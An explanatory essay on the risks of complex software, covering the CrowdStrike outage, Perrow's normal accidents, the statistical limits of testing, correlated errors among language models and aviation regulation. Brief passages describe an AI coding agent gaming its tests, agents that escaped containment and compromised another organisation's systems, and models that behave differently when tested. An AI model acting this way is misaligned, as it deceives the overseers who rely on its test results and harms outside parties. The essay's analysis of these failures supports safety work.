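# Regulation, oversight and sequestration as responses to dangerous complex software, and their limits

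## How can software be dangerous when nothing in it intends harm?

Complex software is software whose parts interact in more ways than its makers can foresee or check. Airlines, hospitals, banks and emergency telephone lines all depend on it. It includes trained AI models, whose behaviour comes from data rather than instructions a programmer wrote. Such software can do serious damage even when nobody intends it. Societies respond in three main ways. They regulate the software by binding its makers to rules, oversee it by having people monitor it with the power to intervene, or sequester it by keeping it away from things it could damage or people who might misuse it.

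### The CrowdStrike outage

At 04:09 UTC on Friday 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, sent a routine update to Falcon, a program that organisations install on their computers to detect attacks. Windows machines that received the update crashed. The company withdrew it 78 minutes later, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). By then it had disabled about 8.5 million devices, according to an estimate in Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024).

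CrowdStrike updates Falcon in two ways. It releases program code in numbered versions, which it tests on its own machines and then with early adopters, and customers may choose to stay a version or two behind. It sends detection rules separately, as data files that describe suspicious patterns. In 2024 it sent these files to every customer at once, because they are meant for responding quickly to new attacks.

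The fault dated from February 2024, when CrowdStrike released code for a new family of rules to detect attacks that abuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange data. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the file defining the family listed 21 input fields, but the code that fed the rules supplied only 20 values. The mismatch had no effect for almost five months because every rule in use had a wildcard in the 21st field, which matches anything, so the program never tried to read the missing value. On 19 July, one of two new rules required a specific match in that field. The program tried to read a 21st item from a list of 20, read memory beyond the end of the list, and failed. Part of Falcon runs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, so its failure crashed the whole computer. That part also loads early in start-up, and many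 machines crashed again each time they restarted.

Several checks might have caught this. The automated tests used a fixed set of 12 cases, all with the wildcard in the 21st field. A stress test in March passed. The validator, a program that inspects each rule file before release, relied on the definition file, assumed 21 inputs and approved the new rule. The component that read the values did not check how long the list was. Four earlier rules of the same family had gone out in March and April without trouble, and CrowdStrike cites that record as one of its reasons for releasing the July rules. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of reasoning false assurance from prior success. It traces the pattern in the approvals that preceded the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, where each flight that survived damage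 to its seals made the next launch easier to approve.

Fewer than one Windows machine in a hundred failed, but important services depended on them. Airlines grounded flights and broadcasters went off air. Police dispatchers in Phoenix took down callers' details by hand, and police in Middletown, Ohio, warned that emergency calls were not getting through, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CrowdStrike IT Outage* (2024). The best measurements are of hospitals. Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, were already probing hospitals' internet addresses for signs of ransomware, so they had data from the day of the outage. They detected disruptions at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals. Of the 1,098 services that went down, 239 directly affected patients, including fetal monitoring and access to scans. Most services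 came back within six hours, but some stayed down for more than two days because technicians had to repair each computer by hand. The method detects which services stopped responding but doesn't measure how many patients were harmed, and it covers only hospitals that use one brand of records software.

### Interactive complexity and tight coupling

The sociologist Charles Perrow had described accidents of this general kind forty years earlier, in the book *Normal Accidents* (1984). He started from the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Ohio University's *Book Review* of Perrow's work recounts the sequence. Pumps in the plant's secondary cooling system stopped. Emergency pumps started, but valves that a maintenance crew had left closed two days earlier blocked the flow, and a repair tag hid one of the two lights that would have shown they were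 closed. A relief valve then opened, as it should have, but stuck open. The control panel indicated that it had closed, because the light was triggered by the signal to close and not by the valve's position. All of this took thirteen seconds. The operators then cut back the emergency water, as they had been trained to do, which made matters worse.

Perrow calls the first ingredient interactive complexity, meaning that the parts of a system can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot easily see. An assembly line has little of it, because a fault in the middle does not disturb the end in unexpected ways. A chemical plant has more, because it may use waste heat from one stage to warm another, which links stages that look separate on paper. The other ingredient, tight coupling, is a lack of slack. Steps must follow in a fixed order and without delay, there are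 few substitutes for a missing part, and a fault spreads before anyone can step in.

A normal accident arises when small failures interact in a system that is both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because their possibility is inherent in the system, not because they are frequent. He explained the word by saying, "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once." More care will not entirely remove the risk of such an accident.

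The two properties vary independently, which gives a grid. The examples come from Perrow's encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dam | Nuclear power plant |
| **Loose coupling** | Post office | University |

When a dam fails, engineers can usually understand why, but they cannot stop the failure from spreading. A university has many unplanned interactions but can work around them: another teacher takes the class, or the students take the course next year. At a post office, the steps are easy to follow and can be delayed. Of these examples, only a nuclear plant combines unplanned interactions with no time to work them out. Perrow's much-disputed advice to redesign, scale back or abandon systems was meant for systems of this kind.

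Falcon's July failure has both properties. The faults in a definition file, a set of tests and a validator, and a missing length check, were each harmless alone, and CrowdStrike blames their "confluence". The coupling lay in the kernel, where an error in one program could crash the whole machine, and in a delivery system that reached every customer at once. It is less certain whether the outage was a normal accident in Perrow's strict sense. John C. Morris and co-authors say it was. An article on the outage published by USENIX, an association for computing professionals, leaves the question open and cites the other half of Perrow's argument, that most serious accidents come from poor management, thin resources and pressure to produce. Perrow reserved the term for cases in which nobody did anything seriously wrong, and so did not apply it even to Chernobyl. CrowdStrike already released its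 program code in stages but did not do the same for its rules. The USENIX article adds that Akamai, another internet company, had solved a similar problem some twenty years before. The outage therefore looks more like a preventable accident with a complex mechanism than a pure case of Perrow's type. Either way, it is an example of complexity risk, the risk of harm from unforeseen interactions and errors with no goal behind them.

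### Why a trained model is harder to inspect

CrowdStrike could repair its fault within days because its engineers could find it. One file specified 21 inputs but the code supplied only 20, an error anyone could see by comparing the two. By 25 July the company had added the missing length check, and by 27 July its build tools compared the two numbers automatically.

A trained AI model has no specification, in the engineer's sense, against which developers can check it line by line. They set up a neural network, in effect a very large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters, and a training program adjusts those numbers until the outputs fit the data. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters. Developers do write guidelines for how a model should behave, but these are targets for the training and do not describe what the parameters compute.

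A model learns from its data, including features of the data that nobody had in mind. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that American health providers used to pick out patients for extra care. Its developers used the past cost of a patient's treatment as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. Less is spent on Black patients in the United States for equivalent conditions, so the model systematically underestimated their needs. The developers were watching for bias and still missed it. No component had broken, and the model had learned to predict cost, as they had set it up to do.

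Repair is harder too. A programmer who finds a bad line of code can change it, but a neural network's behaviour is spread over many parameters, each of which also affects other behaviour, so further training to correct one behaviour can disturb another. Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, give the example of machine translation. Older systems worked in separate stages, labelling the parts of speech, then replacing the words, then fitting the endings, and engineers put a check after each stage to stop errors from spreading. A single network now does the whole job, with no stage in the middle to check. Kroll and colleagues think that replacing many parts with one does not remove the interactions between them, but moves them inside a single component where nobody can see them.

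Bianchi and colleagues also placed AI on Perrow's grid. They judged the systems of the time complex but loosely coupled, since few products fed one model's output straight into another, and they expected future systems to become tightly coupled, like nuclear plants. Their example was a self-driving car that takes instructions through a language model, which would have to connect to the brakes and steering. A screen asking the driver to confirm each operation would loosen the coupling again. They added two dimensions to Perrow's, availability and incompleteness. Availability differs because few people can build a reactor, but many can run a model on ordinary hardware, so something can go wrong in many places around the world. Incompleteness means that developers release models that work only up to a certain level of accuracy, and the paper asks whether anyone would accept a nuclear plant that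 worked 80 per cent of the time. The models also work less well on inputs unlike their training data.

Their classification of AI as loosely coupled has quickly become outdated. Developers now build AI agents, models that act through tools such as a browser or a command line, and have them pass work to one another. Calling these systems "agents" does not settle whether they have goals of their own. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) lists strong coupling among the hazards of these arrangements. It emphasizes the risk that one agent will trust another whose actions are already causing damage, and so spread the error, more than the risk that several agents will independently make the same mistake.

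### Complexity risk, agency risk and misuse

Outages like CrowdStrike's are not rare. In 2025 a policy update inside Google Cloud caused widespread errors for users of its core services, and *Software is infrastructure* (2025) finds that the root cause was similar to CrowdStrike's. Both are cases of complexity risk. The harm was not aimed at anything, and nothing in the software acted to restore the fault after engineers removed it.

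Agency risk is the risk of harm from a system that consistently pursues a goal its makers did not intend. Suppose a company trains an AI agent to write programs and rewards it whenever the programs pass their tests. The agent learns to alter the tests. When the company locks the test files, the agent finds another way to get passing results, because it is still pursuing the same goal.

In misuse, the goal belongs to a person. *Cyber Resiliency* (2024), from GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, compares the faulty CrowdStrike update with the SolarWinds attack, which came to light in 2020. The SolarWinds attackers hid their own code in updates to Orion, a network management program widely used by federal agencies, and got into several government networks. Both incidents harmed customers through a trusted supplier's update, but only the SolarWinds attack was deliberate.

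Barkett and colleagues cite an incident in July 2026 in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating chained together several security flaws, escaped their containment and compromised another organisation's production systems. The incident can be read as agents pursuing a goal or as the result of a badly built test environment, and researchers disagree about which description fits AI systems in general.

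### Regulation, oversight and sequestration

Regulation is a set of binding rules on how makers build software, get it approved, report its failures and pay for the harm it does. After the CrowdStrike outage, for example, the Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress might strengthen outage reporting requirements, which then applied to telephone companies but barely to suppliers of internet services and software.

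Oversight means that people watch a system, or its maker, with the power to correct or stop it. Usually they watch the system while it runs. CrowdStrike's revised procedure for detection rules includes some oversight of this kind. The company first sends a new rule to a small group of machines, collects data on how they behave, and then either extends the release or withdraws the rule. An inspector with authority to halt a release would be overseeing the maker.

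Sequestration keeps dangerous software apart. One of its two forms, isolation, cuts a program off from networks, data or machinery it could affect. The extreme case is a computer with no link to any other. A milder case is running security software outside the Windows kernel, so that a crash would normally end only that program and leave the machine working. CrowdStrike says it moves functions out of the kernel as new versions of Windows allow.

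Access restriction limits which people or organisations may use a program, without changing the program or its connections. For example, a developer may offer a model only to laboratories it has vetted. The opposite policy is to publish an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

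## How much can testing show before a complex program is put to use?

A regulator deciding whether to approve a program, or an operator deciding how closely to watch it, needs some idea of how often it will fail. The obvious way to find out is to run it many times and count the failures. This works when occasional failures are acceptable, but if a program must almost never fail, the tests would take far too long.

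### How long a clean run has to be

Suppose a program fails on each trial with probability p, and that the result of one trial has no bearing on the next. It passes a single trial with probability 1 − p, and it passes n in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which for small p is very close to e⁻ⁿᵖ. Testers want a clean run so long that a program with a failure rate of p or worse would probably not have managed it. If they accept a probability α of being fooled by such a program, they need e⁻ⁿᵖ ≤ α. Taking logarithms gives

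n ≥ −ln(α) / p

The confidence level is 1 − α. At 95 per cent confidence, α is 0.05 and −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3, so testers need about 3/p trials without a failure to show that the failure rate is below p. The 95 per cent means that a program that fails at rate p would pass the test only one time in twenty. It does not mean that a program that passes has a 95 per cent chance of being good enough.

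According to *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009), American aviation regulators require that no safety-critical part of an airliner fail more than once in a billion hours of use. Showing by testing that a program meets this standard would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one copy of the program. Ten thousand copies running side by side would still need 34 years. For a program that does separate tasks and may fail once in 10,000 of them, the test would take about 30,000 tasks without a failure, which many developers could manage. If one failure occurs during the test, supporting the same claim takes about 47,000 tasks.

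The billion-hour requirement follows from the size of the industry. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that at one failure per billion hours, a single critical system has about a one in ten chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft carries many such systems.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993), two engineers at NASA, calculated how long testers would wait, on average, to see one failure in a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy would take 1.14 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years, and budgets for such systems rarely cover even ten years of testing.

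They also considered whether testers could plot the improvement in reliability that usually comes as programmers find and remove bugs, then extend the curve. In one experimental program, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98 per cent after the first repair to under 0.1 per cent after the sixth. On the fitted curve, the program would reach the aviation target after 23 repairs, but the last of those bugs alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Each further gain takes more testing because the frequent bugs appear first. Littlewood and Strigini report that when testers of a military-style command and control system increased their total testing time almost twelvefold, the average time between failures rose less than fourfold.

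Their best-known result puts the same difficulty another way. Suppose an observer starts with no opinion about a program and then watches it run for t₀ hours without a failure. Using Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, they show that the probability of a further t hours without failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. A test of 1,000 hours without failure therefore gives an even chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours, but only a one in ten chance of another 9,000. If the test is the only evidence, an even chance of a billion failure-free hours requires a billion failure-free hours of testing first.

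An observer may start with an opinion of the program, for example because its maker has a good record. But by a similar calculation, after n successes in n projects the chance that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so ten perfect projects still leave a one in twelve chance that the eleventh falls short. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that anyone who is confident of a million-hour program after a thousand-hour test was already confident before the test began.

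### What the formula takes for granted

These calculations assume that the trials are independent, that the inputs resemble those in real use, and that the program does not change. Engineers can come close to meeting all three assumptions with a reactor's shutdown system, but each is harder to meet with AI models that developers frequently update.

Test results are not independent when the test items share a source. If a developer generates 30,000 tasks from 300 templates, a model that misreads one template will probably fail most of the tasks based on it, so the effective number of trials is closer to 300. An agent's steps are also not independent, because each action changes the situation for the next. It therefore makes sense to count each whole task as a trial, rather than each step, but whole tasks take longer to run.

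A program's reliability depends on its inputs, which vary with its surroundings. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be far less reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to use a reliability figure from one setting to calculate the figure for another. People use a general-purpose model for very different purposes, and after release some will think of uses that no tester tried. Some models can also tell when they are being tested, so their behavior in tests may not reliably predict their behavior elsewhere.

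The most damaging assumption for AI is that the program stays the same. When engineers change a conventional program, they can list the lines they altered, but Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad repair can still make the program worse by any amount, and that the only way to be confident in a repair is another long run without failures. Developers who retrain a model have no such list. Strictly, the count goes back to zero with each update. Earlier results still carry some weight if there is reason to think the new version is no worse than the old, but confidence then depends on that reason, which someone has to test too.

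The formula also depends on the unstated condition that somebody notices every failure. If a checker catches only a random half of failures, the clean run must be twice as long. If it cannot detect one kind of failure, no number of trials will reveal that kind. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their argument after twenty years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and found that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible. Testing was now limited partly by how far one could trust the simulator and the program that marks the answers. For much of what people ask of a language model, even defining a correct answer is hard.

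Testing is still useful, because it finds faults and can support modest claims about reliability. Such claims are enough for many jobs, especially those that people now do and often get wrong. Littlewood and Strigini gave the example of robotic surgery, in which a moderately dependable machine might reduce the existing risk. Testing is not enough when a maker or regulator needs a failure rate thousands of times lower than any practical test could confirm.

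### Redundancy and shared mistakes

Engineers have long avoided this problem in hardware by using backup parts, testing each part separately and multiplying the failure rates. If two parts can do the same job and each fails once in 10,000 uses, both fail together once in 100 million uses, provided they fail independently. No one needs to test for 100 million uses to establish this.

N-version programming applies the idea to software. Several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run at once, and a voting mechanism takes the majority answer. If three versions fail independently, each with probability p on a given input, the majority is wrong with probability 3p² − 2p³, or roughly 3p². In Butler and Finelli's example, p is one in a million and the program runs once per second, which gives the system about a one in 100 million chance of failing in an hour. Without the assumption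 of independence, the chance could be anything from zero to about one in 100.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). In their experiment, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked from the same specification and agreed not to discuss it. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. The researchers then ran every program on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program.

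Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if the programs had failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. The shared faults were subtle errors of geometry and arithmetic, and students at different universities made the same ones. For instance, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact mathematics but goes wrong when a computer rounds its numbers.

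Separately written versions of a program can fail on the same input partly because some inputs are harder than others. When one version fails on an input, that is a sign that the input is difficult, so the next version is more likely to fail on it too, even if the two teams never met. Physical backups can also fail together. In 1982 a British Airways Boeing 747 lost all four engines over the Indian Ocean because it had flown into volcanic ash, as Downer recounts. In 1996 the guidance computer of the Ariane 5 rocket shut down on a number too large for it and handed control to an identical backup, which had shut down for the same reason. Using several versions also depends on the mechanism that compares them, and duplicating that mechanism would require another to choose between the duplicates.

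Knight and Leveson tested short programs, of at most about 1,000 lines, and concluded only that voting may help less than theory predicts. Butler and Finelli add that no practical experiment could show whether versions fail independently in the most critical systems. If joint failures happen once in ten million hours, a hundred years of testing will most likely show none, and the testers may wrongly conclude that the versions are independent.

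Language models have made it easy to produce many versions of a program, so researchers have returned to the question. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to AI coding agents built on 23 models and had them write in three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the same kind of entrance test. On a million inputs, two or more versions failed together 429 times, compared with 115 expected. Many versions, across agents and languages, drew the wrong circle around three points. Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group of three, mostly because it removed the effect of a few very bad versions.

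*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. A vote among five programs raised the share of problems solved without error from 88 to 91 per cent, less than half the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. The gain was proportionally smaller still when the programs came from one model, and rewording the request made almost no difference. Failures overlapped most on extreme inputs, where a backup is most needed.

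Models also make the same mistakes outside programming. On questions about Colombian law, models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote of fifteen models scored 84.3 per cent, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. Yet on nearly every question, at least one model had the right answer. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three leading companies' models had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3.

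It is unclear whether better models will make this worse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong, and describes two models from different companies that gave the same answer to almost every question they both got wrong. Nogueira and colleagues found the reverse in code, where stronger models had more distinctive failures. The first study measured whether models chose the same wrong answer, while the second measured whether they failed the same test. Either way, a company that has one model check another's work cannot calculate the chance that both are wrong by multiplying their error rates.

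### Why jetliners are safer than anyone could have proved

By these arguments, nobody could have known in advance that modern airliners would be as safe as they are. John Downer, a sociologist who studies technological failure, notes in a review of the book *Close Calls* that commercial aviation had 51 fatal accidents in 1929, about one for every million miles flown, and that the same rate today would mean more than 7,000 fatal crashes a year. Airliners have come to meet requirements that no test could have confirmed beforehand, and this puzzle is the subject of Downer's book *Rational Accidents* (2023).

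The official calculations do not explain it. They rely on redundancy, which has the weaknesses just described, and they give no figure for software. The industry's software guidance sets no numerical limit on the probability of errors because its drafters did not sufficiently trust any method of estimating it. They prescribed good practice instead. Littlewood and Strigini objected that a very low failure rate was still required, and that good practice did not demonstrate it. In the 2025 talk *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini says that expensive analyses supporting such claims often turn out to be wrong.

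Downer's answer is that the record of older aircraft bears on new ones, because manufacturers change their designs slowly and a new airliner closely resembles its predecessors. Those older aircraft have flown far more hours than any test programme could supply. When one crashes, investigators work out why and the industry alters its designs and procedures. Much of today's safety therefore comes from crashes that killed passengers on earlier flights.

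In April 1988, an eighteen-foot section of the cabin roof tore off Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737, at 24,000 feet. Boeing had divided the aircraft's skin into small panels with reinforcing straps so that any tear would open only a single flap. Engineers had good reason to believe this would work, but they were wrong. *Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer 2010) calls such an event an epistemic accident, one caused by a reasonable but mistaken engineering belief. Perrow's normal accidents depend on coincidence, so they seldom repeat and teach engineers little. Epistemic accidents are likely to happen again until someone corrects the belief, and they are more common in novel designs, where more of the beliefs are untested. Even a small change to an old design can introduce problems that its past record doesn't cover, as when the Boeing 737 MAX crashed twice soon after its maker added new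 flight-control software.

Downer concludes that aviation's methods transfer to other technologies much less easily than people suppose. AI meets his conditions unevenly. It does worst on stable design, because developers replace their models often and the failures of one model reveal little about how the next will fail. It meets the condition on length of service only in part. A model with a million copies running at any moment would accumulate three billion hours in about four months, far faster than any reactor or aircraft type could. But these hours come from public use after release, and the developer may retire the model before anyone has learned much from them.

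Learning from failure is also harder. A plane crash is obvious, but a wrong legal answer or a faulty line of code may go unnoticed for months, or its user may fix it and tell no one. Even when a failure is discovered, developers often cannot trace it to a part they could redesign. Littlewood and Strigini cite evidence that, even in ordinary software, some large systems reach a point where a repair is as likely to do harm as good.

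### What can stand in for tests

Engineers who accept these limits have three replies, each of which supplies part of what tests cannot.

A formal proof is a mathematical demonstration, usually checked by computer, that a program has some property for every possible input. It does not depend on sampling, so the 3/p rule does not apply. A proof that a program never reads past the end of a list would have ruled out the CrowdStrike fault. But a proof concerns a written description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini thought proof tools had improved a great deal, but complained that nobody was recording how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false. A large neural network lacks even a specification precise enough to prove.

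Proof is more useful for a small program placed next to the model. Littlewood and Strigini point to work by Littlewood and the computer scientist John Rushby on pairs of programs in which one is complicated and the other is simple enough to be possibly perfect, meaning free of faults. Suppose the complicated program fails once in 10,000 demands, which testers can establish, and there is a one in 1,000 chance that the simple one contains any fault. Then the pair fails at most once in ten million demands. The two probabilities can be multiplied because a program without faults does not fail even on hard inputs. The one in 1,000 figure is harder to justify. By the (n + 1)/(n + 2) rule, an observer with no prior opinion would want to see 998 similar programs, all flawless, before accepting it.

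*AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) generalizes this kind of design, recommending that engineers treat an AI model as a component they do not trust and check or restrain it from outside while it runs. For example, a hospital might let a model propose a drug dose while a short conventional program refuses anything above a fixed limit. To prevent overdoses, the hospital then has to be sure only of the short program. The safety argument covers the whole system and its purpose, and has to explain how the system works and how it can fail as well as report test scores. Nuclear engineers already thought this way in the early 1990s, when British guidance told them never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so they had to get the rest of their safety from separate equipment.

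The approach works best where AI is a small part of a machine with one job. Bloomfield and Rushby describe systems ranging from cars in which AI only interprets camera images to agents that do whatever a person at a computer might do. For systems close to such agents, it is hard to say what the guard should forbid, and the guard may itself have to be an AI model. They ask that such a guard be different from the model it monitors and demonstrably more reliable. The measurements of shared errors suggest that buying a model from another company will not easily provide that difference. Bloomfield and Rushby also call the attempt to make opaque models trustworthy from within intractable. Many AI researchers would dispute that judgement, which comes from a two-page position paper, but the case for external checks does not depend on it.

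Under gradual deployment, a program goes into use before its reliability has been fully established. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that society might openly accept a looser requirement early in a system's life, as a political decision about risk, and tighten it with experience. Their formula gives a rough guide to how quickly use can expand. If a program has run without failure for some total time and then runs for the same amount again, the chance of at least one failure in the new period is one half. If it runs for only a tenth of that amount, the chance is about 9 per cent. Expanding in small steps does not prevent the first failure, but it exposes fewer people when that failure occurs.

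For a small first release to work, the maker has to notice failures, leave the program unchanged while it accumulates hours of use, and be able to withdraw it. Any failure must also be one that its victims and everyone else can survive. Where a single failure would be intolerable, even a small release is risky, because nobody has measured the program's failure rate.

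## Where has regulation made dangerous software safer, and where has it failed?

No practical test can confirm that the most dangerous software fails as rarely as it must, so regulators rely on other requirements. Aviation regulators examine how a manufacturer writes its software. Medical regulators require evidence before a device goes on sale and reports of harm afterwards. Financial regulators limit what a trading program can do while it runs. All three kinds of regulation have long records, but there are no unregulated airliners, for example, to compare with the regulated ones, so it is easier to tell how safe an industry became than how much its rules contributed.

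### Aviation: rigour in proportion to the damage

DO-178C, the aviation software guidance, sets no numerical limit on software errors. RTCA, an American standards body, and its European counterpart issued the current version in 2011. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, accepts DO-178C as a way to show that software is safe. Manufacturers may in principle show this another way, but they almost always use DO-178C.

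Engineers assign each program one of five levels based on how its failure would affect the aircraft. The level determines how many objectives the developers must meet and how thoroughly their tests must exercise the code.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: probable loss of the aircraft | 71 | Each condition's separate effect on a decision |
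| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | Both outcomes of every decision |
| C | Major: much heavier workload for the crew, possible injuries | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No set share of the code |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | Nothing |

DO-178C requires developers to link each requirement to the code that implements it and to a test, and to account for any code that no requirement calls for. At level A, someone other than the author must check the work for 30 of the 71 objectives. As a compromise, level A testing has to show only that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. A decision with ten yes-or-no conditions has 1,024 possible combinations, too many to test throughout a large program, but eleven tests can be enough to meet this rule.

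These rules don't suit neural networks. Nearly every line of a network's program runs on every input, so a single test could satisfy the coverage rule while revealing almost nothing about what the network has learned. It is also impossible to trace a requirement to a particular parameter.

Aviation's other main rule, set by an international convention, is that the country where an airliner crashes must investigate to prevent another crash, not to assign blame. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates. It cannot make rules, but it is independent of the FAA and can criticise the agency, which must reply to its recommendations.

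The airline industry's safety record is very good. Between February 2009 and January 2025, no crash of an American passenger airline killed more than one person. Even before then, investigators attributed few accidents to the aircraft themselves. Downer (2009), in *Watching the Watchmaker*, cites a count of 163 major accidents between 1982 and 1991. Investigators found a cause for 120, and attributed 12.5 per cent of those to the aircraft's design or systems and 71.7 per cent to human error. These figures probably understate the aircraft's share, because virtually any factor in an accident can be labelled human error, including a designer's failure to provide a backup, as Leveson and Turner (1993) point out in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*.

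Downer attributes aviation's safety record to manufacturers learning from crashes and changing their designs slowly, which leaves formal rules only part of the credit. In *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, he doubts that regulators could have enforced either practice completely. For example, they can demand more scrutiny for a new design than for a "light modification", but they cannot define a light modification exactly. Still, governments made crash investigations compulsory, so the law deserves credit for some of the learning. It is harder to tell how much the software standard DO-178C contributed. It is meant to prevent code from departing from the software's requirements, and investigators have traced hardly any fatal airliner accidents to such departures, but the requirements themselves can be wrong.

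### Why regulators rely on the manufacturer

The FAA appoints engineers employed by the manufacturers to do most of this checking. These designees, who typically have 15 to 20 years' experience, oversee tests and approve designs on the FAA's behalf. In 1980 there were about three designees for each member of the FAA's certification staff, and by 1992 there were eleven. Auditors concluded in 1993 that designees were doing 90 to 95 per cent of the regulatory work.

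The FAA uses designees partly to save money, but Downer argues that it would need them even with an unlimited budget, because applying the rules takes knowledge that only insiders have. In one test, engineers fire dead birds from a cannon into a running jet engine. The birds must hit the engine's most vulnerable point, which depends on the shape of the blades and the speed and weight of the bird. The FAA specified 200 knots and argued that a faster bird would put less stress on the blade. The pilots' association doubted this, and some critics wanted 250 knots. Settling a detail like this, in one test of one part, takes materials scientists, statisticians and ornithologists.

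Software made the dependence worse. An internal FAA review in 1989 found that agency staff knew too little about the flight management system of the new Boeing 747-400 to contribute usefully to the test requirements, and had delegated nearly all the work on the system. Branches that handled advanced computers delegated the most, and those that handled aircraft structures delegated the least.

Downer calls the result second-order regulation. The FAA cannot judge the aircraft directly, so it judges whether the people who can are competent and honest. Official reviews have defended this arrangement on the grounds that manufacturers also want to avoid crashes. For example, after several accidents gave McDonnell Douglas's DC-10 a bad reputation, airlines stopped buying it, and the company eventually had to merge with Boeing. Downer finds this argument credible but incomplete, because a company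 that has staked its future on a new aircraft is also under pressure to finish it quickly.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up at steep angles. Boeing added a program called MCAS, which tilted the horizontal tail to bring the nose down when a sensor showed too steep an angle. It relied on one sensor at a time. In October 2018 a faulty reading made MCAS push down the nose of a Lion Air flight more than twenty times, while the pilots fought to raise it, until the aircraft hit the sea. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed after a similar failure. The two crashes killed 346 people.

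Delegation had gone further since Downer wrote. Under a system introduced at Boeing in 2009, the company chose the designees and organised them in its own unit, so the FAA no longer vetted each one. The inspector general of the US Department of Transportation reported in 2020 that the FAA had initially delegated 28 of the aircraft's 87 certification plans to this unit, and 79 of 91 by November 2016. Important FAA officials did not know that during development Boeing had made MCAS about four times as powerful, raising the most it could move the tail at once from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and had extended it to low speeds.

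The safety case also assumed that pilots would recognise and respond to a mistaken MCAS activation within about four seconds. A committee of the US House of Representatives found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012, and had judged the result catastrophic. The National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing's later simulator tests moved the tail without simulating the sensor failure that would cause the movement, so the test pilots did not get the stall warning and the conflicting speed and altitude readings that both crews faced.

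Because Boeing assumed pilots would cope, it also rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major" rather than catastrophic. Aviation rules require stricter checks for more severe failures, so this mistaken assumption weakened the checks on the whole system. The program did what its requirements specified. Leveson and Turner had observed 25 years earlier that most computer-related accidents come from errors in the requirements rather than the code.

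In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about systems such as MCAS, and restores the FAA's say over who serves as a designee. The FAA may not delegate approval of a new kind of critical feature until it has checked the assumptions about how people will respond. Congress also set a deadline for modern crew-alerting systems, but in 2022 it exempted two later versions of the MAX in return for other safety changes.

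The MAX supports Downer's claim that the FAA depends on insiders. It also shows how badly second-order regulation can go when the regulator stops choosing those insiders. But outsiders could have found some of the problems. They could have seen from a diagram that MCAS relied on one sensor, and measured pilots' reactions in a simulator. The FAA might therefore answer such questions itself while still delegating the details of turbine blades.

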